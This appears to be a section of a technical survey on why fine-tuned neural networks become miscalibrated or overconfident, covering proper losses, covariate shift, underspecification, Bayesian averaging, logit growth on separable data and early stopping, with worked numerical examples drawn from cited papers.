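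A less flexible model can minimise the same loss and still be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one input feature and two equally common classes. The feature is spread evenly between −3 and 1 in the first class, and between −1 and 3 in the second. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest loss gives a probability of about 0.79 at 0.9, where the true value is 0.5, and about 0.83 at 1.1, where the true value is 1. A constant prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

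Linear probing is logistic regression on frozen features, so it can fail in the same way when the features do not suit the task. Full fine-tuning can also change the features, which gives it more flexibility to fit the true probabilities.

### When an imperfect minimum is good enough

No real network reaches the true probabilities everywhere, but calibration requires less than that. For two-class problems, Błasiok and colleagues show that a network is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for adjusting its outputs after training would lower its expected loss. The rules they consider, such as "replace every 0.95 with 0.90", use only the network's prediction and not the input. This rule lowers the loss if answers at 0.95 are right only 90% of the time, but if they are right 95% of the time, replacing 0.95 with any other value raises the loss.

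They also prove an approximate version, which limits the adjustments to simple ones. A rule may add between −4 and 4 to the logit, and the amount added may not change faster than the logit itself. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in expected cross-entropy that such a rule can achieve. Then

$$2s^2 \le G \le 4s$$

where $s$ is a measure of miscalibration. To compute it, one takes the gap between the label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability, multiplies it by a slowly varying function of the logit with values between −1 and 1, and averages the product over all inputs. The measure $s$ is the largest size of this average for any such function. If simple adjustments can reduce the loss by at most 0.02, $s$ is at most 0.1. If they can reduce it by at most 0.0002, $s$ is at most 0.01. The inequality also works in the other direction, so a network whose loss falls a lot after a simple adjustment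 cannot have been close to calibrated.

This result helps explain why some large networks are well calibrated without any correction. A deep network can represent a simple adjustment of its own logits with a little extra depth, so after thorough training, no such adjustment should lower the loss much further. Błasiok and colleagues present this as a heuristic explanation, since nobody has proved that gradient descent always finds these adjustments.

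The explanation also concerns the expected loss (the loss on the full distribution), not the training loss. Błasiok and colleagues assume that training minimises the expected loss, and argue that this is reasonable for networks trained on massive datasets, in contrast to older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly and were often poorly calibrated. A network fine-tuned with several passes over a few thousand examples may be more like the older classifiers, even if its pre-training data were enormous. The effect of repeated passes on confidence is a separate question from how the network behaves on new kinds of input, which even unlimited fine-tuning data would not settle.

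### Inputs with zero training probability

The expected risk weights the loss at each input by $P(x)$, so predictions at inputs where $P(x)$ is zero do not affect it. Suppose the training source produces only daytime photographs, and three functions agree on all of them. On an infrared night photograph of a fox, the first gives "fox" a probability of 0.99, the second gives "badger" 0.99, and the third gives each of the three species one third. All three have the same expected risk, and no number of extra daytime photographs would distinguish them.

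*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to motivate a different approach to uncertainty. The paper's example is a weather chatbot trained only on questions about the weather, although users can type anything. Even with infinitely many weather questions, a developer cannot minimise the expected loss over everything that users might type.

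A held-out test set from the same source also contains no night photographs, so it can show only whether the network predicts well between its training examples.

The loss leaves these predictions open, so they depend on other parts of the training run, such as the pre-trained weights, the architecture and the optimiser. If pre-training included many night photographs, the network may compute similar features for a fox by day and by night, and a head fitted to daytime pictures may then work well on both. Pre-training can therefore make a fine-tuned network much better on unfamiliar inputs than we would expect from the loss alone. But similar features also produce similar confidence, and nothing in the fine-tuning loss lowers that confidence if the network is right less often at night.

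The training loss only weakly constrains predictions for rare inputs. Suppose 1% of training inputs belong to a group in which "fox" is right 70% of the time, but the network assigns it a probability of 0.9. Correcting this would reduce the expected loss by only about 0.0015. A fine-tuning set of 3,000 examples would also contain only about 30 members of the group, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

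### How calibration breaks when the mix of inputs changes

Calibration can also fail when every new input resembles something in the training data, as in the earlier example of day and night photographs. In a simpler case, the network gives "fox" a probability of 0.8 for every photograph in two equally common groups. Foxes appear in 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, so the network is calibrated overall, but its probability is 0.1 too high if new photographs come only from the second group.

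The adjustment test of Błasiok and colleagues does not detect this weakness, because both groups receive the same prediction and a rule that uses only the prediction cannot treat them differently. The network passes the test perfectly on the training distribution but becomes miscalibrated when the mix of groups changes. For the same reason, a temperature fitted on held-out data from the old source may not be right for a new one.

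Log loss does reward separating the groups. A network that predicted 0.9 for the first group and 0.7 for the second would have an expected loss of 0.468, compared with 0.500 for one that predicted 0.8 for both. A flexible network with enough data would therefore learn the difference. A network might miss it if the frozen features do not distinguish the groups, or if the fine-tuning set is too small to show that their rates differ.

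Covariate shift does not harm calibration if the network has learned $p(y \mid x)$ exactly on the training source and every new input is of a kind that has positive probability there. The shift changes how often each input occurs but, by definition, not $p(y \mid x)$, so the network's probabilities remain correct for each input and therefore for any mixture of inputs.

When the learned probabilities are only approximately right, a shift can increase the network's average excess loss, meaning its loss above that of the true probabilities, by at most a factor of $W$. Here $W$ is the largest factor by which the shift makes any kind of input more common. In the two-group example, $W$ is 2 because the second group goes from half of the inputs to all of them. For a group that goes from 1% to 50%, $W$ is 50, and an error too small to notice in the training source can become serious. For inputs that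 never occurred in training, $W$ is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the excess loss.

### Many networks that fit equally well

The argument about zero-probability inputs shows that many functions can have the same risk, but not that ordinary training produces different ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on data from other sources.

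One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. In the early stages, the number of infections grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, and only this difference can be estimated from early data. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, as does a transmission rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second. A fitting procedure that returns one pair doesn't indicate that the other fits just as well.

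D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in fine-tuned networks. They took one large image network, pre-trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times, changing only the random seed and how they initialised the new weights. All 30 networks reached an accuracy of about 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The researchers compared the networks' answers on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. They did the same with 50 smaller networks trained on ImageNet from scratch. The table gives the average percentage of images on which two networks of the same kind disagreed.

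| Networks | ImageNet | ImageNet, only classes also in ObjectNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 30 times from one pre-trained network | 6.4 | 9.4 | 25.3 |
| Trained from scratch 50 times | 16.0 | 24.5 | 50.9 |

Disagreement was lower among the fine-tuned networks on every test set, but it still rose from 9.4% to 25.3% on the same classes. Some increase is unsurprising because ObjectNet is harder, and the fine-tuned networks got only 52.0% of its images right. When two networks disagree, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy on those images is at most 50%. If their average confidence on those images is above 50%, they are overconfident there on average.

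D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage. They show calibration curves for two of the ten. The curves were nearly identical for each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different for a fifth type absent from that data. A hospital that had checked calibration only on the familiar cameras would have had no basis for choosing between the two networks. The test set for the fifth camera type had only 287 images, and two selected networks are not enough to establish how common such differences are.

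Besides underspecification, networks can fail on new data because relying on the wrong pattern reduces the training loss. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they already suspected. The ink did predict cancer in those images, so ERM would tend to produce networks that all use it. Comparing several runs reveals underspecification, because the runs disagree, but it can miss a mistake that they all share. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that an ensemble will be confidently wrong if all its members are.

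### What averaging over weights would change

ERM reports the probabilities of one set of weights, even if other sets fit the data equally well. The Bayesian alternative is to average the predictions of all plausible weights $w$, giving each a share according to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \text{data})\,dw$$

The effect on confidence is easiest to see with two classes, where a single logit $a$ determines the probability through the sigmoid function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Suppose that, across the plausible weights, the logit for a given input follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average of $\sigma(a)$ has no exact formula, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation with three steps:

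1. Replace $\sigma(a)$ with $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The two curves are very similar.
2. Average over $a$. This integral is exact, because $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a$, and the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. The result is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,m / \sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)$.
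3. Replace $\Phi$ with the sigmoid again.

This gives

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

With a mean logit of 4, the averaged confidence depends on the variance as follows.

| Variance of the logit | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

A single network with a logit of 4 has a confidence of 0.98 in every column. At a variance of 20, the standard deviation of the logit is about 4.5, and nearly a fifth of the plausible weight settings would give the opposite answer. Because of this disagreement, averaging the predictions over all the plausible settings lowers the confidence to 0.79.

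The formula resembles temperature scaling, except that the divisor depends on the variance at each input. Averaging can leave the confidence at 0.98 for a familiar photograph and reduce it to 0.79 for an unfamiliar one, which may help separate right answers from wrong ones.

The sign of the logit stays the same, so the averaged network gives the same answers as one with logit $m$. A comparison based on accuracy would therefore not show any benefit of this approximation. The multi-class version presented in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) divides each class's logit by its own factor, so the top class can change. For example, a logit of 4 with a variance of 20 shrinks to 1.34, which is below a competing logit of 2 with no variance.

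The formula requires a logit variance for each input, which Kristiadi and colleagues obtain with a Laplace approximation. This places a normal distribution around the trained weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would sharply raise the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty, and wide where it would have little effect. If only the head's weights are treated as uncertain, an input with features $\phi$ has a logit variance of $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those weights. The variance is large when an input depends on features whose weights the fine-tuning data barely constrained. Developers can apply this method to a trained network without retraining it.

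Kristiadi and colleagues focused on inputs very far from the training data. An earlier theorem by Hein and colleagues covers networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers brings such a network's confidence closer and closer to 1. With averaging over weights, the mean logit grows in proportion to the input, but so does its standard deviation, and the confidence levels off. For example, if doubling the input raises the mean logit from 4 to 8 and its variance from 20 to 80, the single network's confidence rises from 0.98 to 0.9997. The averaged confidence rises only from 0.79 to 0.80, and would never exceed 0.81 at any larger multiple of the input. Kristiadi and colleagues prove such a bound for two-class networks, even if only the last layer has a distribution over its weights.

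The theorem has limited direct relevance to fine-tuned language models, because text cannot be multiplied by a large number and attention layers do not fit the theorem's assumptions. The limiting confidence also need not be close to one half, since it depends on the spread of the weights, which depends on the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues note that a wider prior lowers confidence far from the data but can make the network underconfident on familiar inputs.

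### The case for uniform predictions off the training domain

Averaging leaves open how low confidence should be on an input unlike anything in training. Liu and colleagues (2020) answer this with a minimax argument, which looks for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose a network has no information about the right answer, and an opponent may choose the true label after seeing the prediction. With $K$ classes, a uniform prediction gives each class a probability of $1/K$, so its loss is $\log K$ whatever the opponent chooses. Any other prediction gives at least one class a probability below $1/K$, and the opponent can cause a higher loss by choosing that class.

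With three classes, the uniform prediction has a cross-entropy loss of 1.10 whichever class is correct, while a prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a worst-case loss of 4.61. The uniform prediction also has the lowest worst-case loss under squared error on the probabilities and under a broad family of other proper losses.

Liu and colleagues combine this result with the ordinary prediction for familiar inputs. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that an input belongs to the training domain, the minimax prediction is

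$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction learned from the training data. A network that gives "fox" 0.98 among three species would reduce this to about 0.66 if it judged an input equally likely to lie inside or outside the domain.

To apply this rule, a developer must measure how far an input lies from the training data. An ordinary classification head does not measure this distance. Its logits depend on where the input's features lie relative to the boundaries between classes, so an input far from all the training examples can still receive high confidence if it is also far from a boundary. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the head with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples, and constrain the earlier layers so that different inputs do not have the same features.

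Another way is to add a term to the training objective for inputs outside the labelled data. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) penalises logits that are far from zero at a chosen set of unlabelled "context points". Zero logits give a uniform softmax, so the penalty pulls the network towards the minimax prediction at those points. This constrains some of the predictions that ERM leaves undecided, but the developer must choose the context points in advance. A penalty on night photographs, for example, may not affect photographs taken under water.

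The minimax argument's weak point is that it assumes an adversary. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform prediction is conservative, because real data are not always adversarial. They give the example of a pickup truck shown to a classifier that has the broader class "truck" but no class for pickups. Covariate shift is an even clearer case. If the wildlife classifier is right on 80% of night photographs, a uniform prediction makes its confidence 47 percentage points too low. The argument makes most sense for inputs that belong to no known class, or where overconfident errors are so harmful that underconfidence is acceptable.

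### How Bayesian averaging can fail under covariate shift

Averaging over weights can also make predictions worse than those of a single trained network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied small image networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the posterior much more closely than most alternatives. In one example they cite, a network on CIFAR-10, averaging beat the MAP estimate by more than five percentage points of accuracy on ordinary test images. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, accuracy was 44% with averaging and 69% with the MAP estimate.

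Their explanation starts with pixels that are always black in the training images, such as the corners in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by zero throughout training, so it has no effect on the training loss and its posterior distribution is the same as its prior. When noise brightens the corner pixel at test time, the Bayesian network multiplies that brightness by random draws from the prior and passes the result to the next layer. In a MAP network, weight decay pulls the same weight to zero, so the network ignores the corner.

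Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the input features is constant across the training data, as it is for pixels that are always black. For convolutional networks, the same holds for small patches of the image. Noise tends to break these constant relationships, and it was among the corruptions that hurt the Bayesian networks most. Deep ensembles mostly avoid the problem because each member is approximately a MAP estimate. A prior with little variance in the directions that the data leave undetermined improved the Bayesian networks but did not fully solve the problem.

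The protection depends on weight decay. Izmailov and colleagues note that without it, the irrelevant weights keep their initial values. Many fine-tuning runs use no weight decay, but full fine-tuning starts most weights from pre-trained values, which should be much more useful than random ones. The experiments used networks trained from scratch and measured accuracy, so they do not show how often Bayesian fine-tuning fails or what happens to its calibration.

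They also do not contradict the averaging formula of Kristiadi and colleagues, which treats the logit as a linear function of the uncertain weights. Izmailov and colleagues point out that models linear in their weights usually avoid the failure, because the average prediction and the MAP prediction then coincide. For example, suppose a feature is zero in all the fine-tuning data, and its weight in a two-class head has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. If the feature has the value 3 in a new input, it adds 9 to the variance of the logit and nothing to the mean. If the logit has a mean of 4 and no other uncertainty, the answer stays the same, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.87. In a deep Bayesian network, the effects of random first-layer weights pass through many nonlinear steps and can change the answer. Averaging over the head alone avoids that risk, but the fall in confidence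 still comes entirely from the prior variance, because the fine-tuning data contain no information about that weight.

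## Theory: why training pushes confidence towards one

Gaps in the training data can make a network's confidence too high or too low. ERM also has a bias towards overconfidence, because a network that classifies every training example correctly can still reduce the cross-entropy loss by producing larger logits.

In the earlier photograph example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave the correct label "deer" a loss of 0.41. Doubling all three logits reduces the loss to 0.14, and multiplying them by five reduces it to 0.007, though the predicted label is still "deer". *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) proves that multiplying the logits by a number above 1 never changes the top class and never lowers its probability. The softmax reaches a probability of exactly 1 only in the limit of infinite logits, so the loss can always be reduced a little further.

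Mistakes on the training examples limit this growth. Consider a two-class task in which every logit has the same size $s$, positive for one answer and negative for the other, so that the confidence is always $\sigma(s)$. If a share $a$ of the answers is right, the average loss is

$$L(s) = a\log(1+e^{-s}) + (1-a)\log(1+e^{s})$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(s) = a$, that is, when confidence equals accuracy. If 99% of the training answers are right, the best value of $s$ is about 4.6. If all of them are right, there is no best value, because a larger $s$ always lowers the loss. Minimising the training loss therefore moves confidence towards accuracy on the training examples. A network that gets 100% of those right but only 90% of new ones will end up overconfident by nearly ten percentage points if training continues long enough.

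### Logit growth on separable data

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how this growth proceeds in logistic regression. They assume that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every example correctly. They also assume plain gradient descent with a small enough step size and no weight decay. After $t$ steps, the weights are

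$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a logit with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows much more slowly than $\log t$ for the rest. The direction of the weights therefore converges, while their length grows without limit.

Logarithmic growth appears even with a single weight $w$ and a single positive example whose feature is 1. When $w$ is large, the loss and the size of its gradient are both close to $e^{-w}$. With very small steps, the weight follows $dw/dt = e^{-w}$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The solution is $w = \log(t + c)$, where $c$ depends on the starting value, and the loss is $1/(t+c)$. The weight grows more slowly as the gradient shrinks, but it never stops growing. When there are many examples,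 those with the smallest logits have by far the largest gradients, so they determine the final direction of the weights.

For the training examples closest to the boundary, the logit grows like $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the logit, which makes the gap between the confidence and 1 about ten times smaller. The logit of an example twice as far from the boundary grows twice as fast.

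The theorem holds from any starting point, and Soudry and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy with several classes. The theorem applies directly to linear probing if the frozen features separate the classes. In full fine-tuning the features change, so the theorem does not cover the whole run. *Position* (2026) cites an extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by some power of that number. Transformers are not quite homogeneous because of their biases and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

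The direction also depends on the optimiser. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work showing that stochastic gradient descent leads to the same direction as plain gradient descent, while Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, leads to a different one. The growth of the logits depends much less on such details, because in any network and with any optimiser, the cross-entropy on an example can approach zero only if the gap between the correct class's logit and the others grows without limit.

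### Why a small fine-tuning set is easy to separate

A dataset is separable whenever its feature vectors are linearly independent, whatever the labels are. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. If the two classes are labelled $+1$ and $-1$ and the feature vectors are linearly independent, some weight vector $w$ satisfies $w^{\top}x_i = y_i$ for all $n$ examples, which gives every logit the right sign. A head that reads 768 features, a common number in small language models, can therefore fit 768 linearly independent examples even if their labels are random.

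The head may be unable to fit several thousand random labels, but real labels are easier to fit because pre-training often produces features that already group examples by class. Full fine-tuning can also move the features until the classes separate. Even the rank-8 LoRA correction from the earlier example has 65,536 trained weights, many more than there are examples in a typical small fine-tuning set. This helps explain why large networks can so often fit every label, although counting weights does not prove that a nonlinear network can do so.

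A sample can be separable even when the right answers are uncertain. In the earlier example of blurred photographs, the correct probability of "fox" is 0.80 for every picture. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 100 such photographs, each slightly different and each with one label. A flexible network can use irrelevant details to tell them apart and give all 100 labels a probability close to 1. It will tend to give one label an equally high probability on a new blurred photograph, even though the details it used in training don't help there.

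### What large logits cost on new inputs

The two-class task with logits of size $s$ shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the model answers correctly on 95% of inputs from the fine-tuning source and 70% of shifted inputs. The formula above, applied to test data, gives the NLL.

| Logit size $s$ | Confidence | NLL, 95% right | NLL, 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
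| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.40 | 2.40 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. On the shifted inputs, the NLL is lowest at $s = 0.85$ and almost four times as high at $s = 8$. Once the logits are large, right answers contribute almost nothing to the NLL, and each further unit of $s$ raises it by roughly the share of wrong answers. That share is about 0.30 on the shifted inputs and 0.05 on familiar ones, so the same growth in the logits raises the NLL about six times as much on the shifted inputs.

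Temperature scaling on held-out data from the fine-tuning source would shrink the logits from 8 to 2.94. This would remove more than 80% of the avoidable loss on the shifted inputs, even though the temperature was not fitted to them. The NLL there would still be 0.93 instead of 0.61, because the right temperature depends on the model's accuracy on the shifted inputs, which the developer has not measured.

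The example is pessimistic in giving shifted inputs the same logits as familiar ones. Suppose instead that a network has logits of 2.94 on familiar inputs and 0.85 on shifted ones, and is calibrated on both. If further training multiplies all its logits by 2.7, its confidence on the shifted inputs rises from 0.70 to 0.91, while its accuracy on them stays at 70%.

Soudry and colleagues derive a more general version of this result. If the limiting direction $\hat w$ misclassifies even one example in a validation set, the validation loss eventually rises at least in proportion to $\log t$. They also trained a convolutional image network on CIFAR-10 from scratch for 4,000 epochs:

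| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. If nearly all of the final loss comes from wrong answers, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true label.

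Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising validation loss does not mean the network is getting worse, and recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training. That is reasonable for someone who needs only the network's answers. For the doctor who reviews the cases where the network's confidence is low, the network at epoch 4,000 could well be worse than the one at epoch 50, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

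### ReLU networks far from the data

The architecture is another source of high confidence, separate from the growth of logits during training. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the theorem mentioned earlier about multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many combinations of active and inactive units, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it.

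Now take an input $x$ and move outwards through the points $\alpha x$ for larger and larger $\alpha$. The path can cross only finitely many regions and can never return to one, so it eventually stays in a single region for good. In that region, the logit for class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^{\top}x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest slope $v_k^{\top}x$ pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and its softmax probability approaches 1. An exact tie between the largest slopes would prevent this. Hein and colleagues therefore require that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, in which case ties occur only for a negligible set of directions.

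For instance, if the gap between two logits is $0.5\alpha - 1$, the confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 4$, 0.98 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 20$. A temperature of 2 only delays this, and the confidence still reaches 0.9999 at $\alpha = 38$.

The theorem holds for any weights that meet the condition, trained or not, so it does not show that ERM causes the problem. Training affects how soon the confidence becomes high, because larger weights make the slopes steeper. Hein and colleagues also show that a classifier trained with cross-entropy need not be confident far from the training data. If its logits are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples, these functions are close to zero far from all the examples, so the probabilities are close to uniform.

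Real shifted inputs are seldom far away in this sense. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. A fox photographed at night stays within that range, just as one photographed by day does. If a network is overconfident on the night picture, this is probably because of how it uses the features of ordinary images, not because of its behaviour at infinity.

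### What normalisation changes in transformers

Transformers also contain a component that prevents logits from growing without limit as the input moves away from the data. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a feature vector, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each feature. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove that the result always satisfies

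$$\lVert \mathrm{LN}(z)\rVert \le \max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt d + \lVert\beta\rVert$$

where $d$ is the number of features. However extreme the input, a head that reads normalised features receives a vector of limited length, so its logits are bounded. Naim and colleagues point out that the normalisation must come directly before the output layer. Normalising inside the earlier layers is not enough, because residual connections can carry large unnormalised values past it.

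Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study the same question for fully connected networks of infinite width, trained to convergence with squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the network's average output over random initialisations grow without limit away from the data. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps that average bounded. In small experiments with one input variable, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

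The guarantee depends on how training sets the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer normalisation, some weights that minimise the training loss still produce arbitrarily large outputs. Both papers also study regression, where a bounded output is useful in itself.

In classification, a bound on the logits does not prevent overconfidence unless the bound is small. With 768 features, scales of 1 and shifts of 0, the normalised vector has a length of at most 27.7. If the head's weight vectors for two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, the gap between their logits can reach almost 14 before any biases, which gives a confidence of 0.999999. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* proves that, for $K$ classes and a logit vector of length $L$, the confidence is at most

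$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-2L}}$$

With three classes, this cap is 0.79 for a length of 1 but 0.9999 for a length of 5.

Layer normalisation therefore removes the effect that Hein and colleagues describe but not the one that Soudry and colleagues describe. Gradient descent can still enlarge the head's weights, which enlarges the logits of both familiar and shifted inputs. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) observed in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* that the weights of transformer language models grow during training, including T5's pre-training. But when a layer feeds into a normalisation step, growth in its weights need not enlarge the logits, so this is only indirect evidence of rising confidence.

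### Overconfidence without a perfect fit

Logistic regression can be overconfident even when the data are not separable. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, study a case that looks ideal for ERM. The labels come from a logistic model, the inputs are normally distributed, and there are many more examples $n$ than weights $d$. They prove that the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5, in the limit where $n$ and $d$ both grow and their ratio $d/n$ approaches a small constant. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to $d/n$, so doubling the number of examples about halves it.

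The reason is that the fitted weights $\hat w$ have both the wrong length and the wrong direction. When the model predicts a probability $p$ for a class, the true share of that class among such inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_\star\rVert\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the fitted and true weights, $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the predicted logit and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Suppose the true weights have length 2, the fitted weights have length 2.2, and the angle between them is 18 degrees. When the model predicts 0.90, the true share is then about 0.85. Correcting the length alone would bring it to about 0.88. The rest of the gap comes from the error in direction, because inputs with the same predicted logit have different true logits.

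Bai and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 weights. This matters for linear probing, where a developer may fit a head with several hundred weights to a few thousand examples. The head can then be overconfident even if it makes mistakes on the training set and the test inputs come from the same source as the training data. The theorem does not give the size of the effect for real features, which are not normally distributed and may not satisfy a logistic model.

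ERM does not always produce overconfident models. Bai and colleagues replace the sigmoid with another curve and a matching loss, and the fitted model is then underconfident over part of the range. They also note that penalising the length of the weight vector generally reduces calibration error, but that the best penalty strength for calibration may not be the best for accuracy.

### What keeps confidence below one in practice

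Few fine-tuning runs last long enough to approach the limit in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Three epochs on 5,000 examples in batches of 32 take about 470 steps, and because the logits grow logarithmically, each further increase takes more steps than the last. But a confidence of 0.99 needs a logit of only 4.6 in a two-class task, so a short run can still produce overconfidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that the number of epochs considerably affects the calibration of fine-tuned text-generating models.

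Wu and colleagues give the clearest theoretical case for stopping early. They consider logistic regression with at least as many effective dimensions as training examples and with labels that the features don't fully determine. The training data are then separable, although the distribution they come from is not. If gradient descent runs forever, the expected loss on new data goes to infinity. The predicted probabilities all go to 0 or 1 while the true ones lie in between, so the calibration error never falls below a positive constant. If training stops at an ideal moment, the expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as $n$ grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

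The ideal time to stop training depends on the true weights, which are unknown, but the validation loss is a practical substitute. Wu and colleagues define the calibration error as the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, and show that it is at most half of the excess expected loss. If the expected loss is within 0.02 of the minimum, the typical gap is at most 0.1. Validation error does not bound the gap in this way. Soudry and colleagues' advice to ignore a rising validation loss is therefore risky when people use the probabilities. It may be risky even when they do not, because Wu and colleagues prove that, for a class of problems with noisy labels, models which fit every training label need exponentially many examples to reach a near-optimal error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

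Weight decay gives the logits a finite optimum. Wu and colleagues show that stopping after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ resembles a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, so a longer run acts like a weaker penalty. The two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor of less than 3.5. This comparison assumes that gradient descent starts at zero. In full fine-tuning, early stopping keeps the weights close to their pre-trained values, while ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero.

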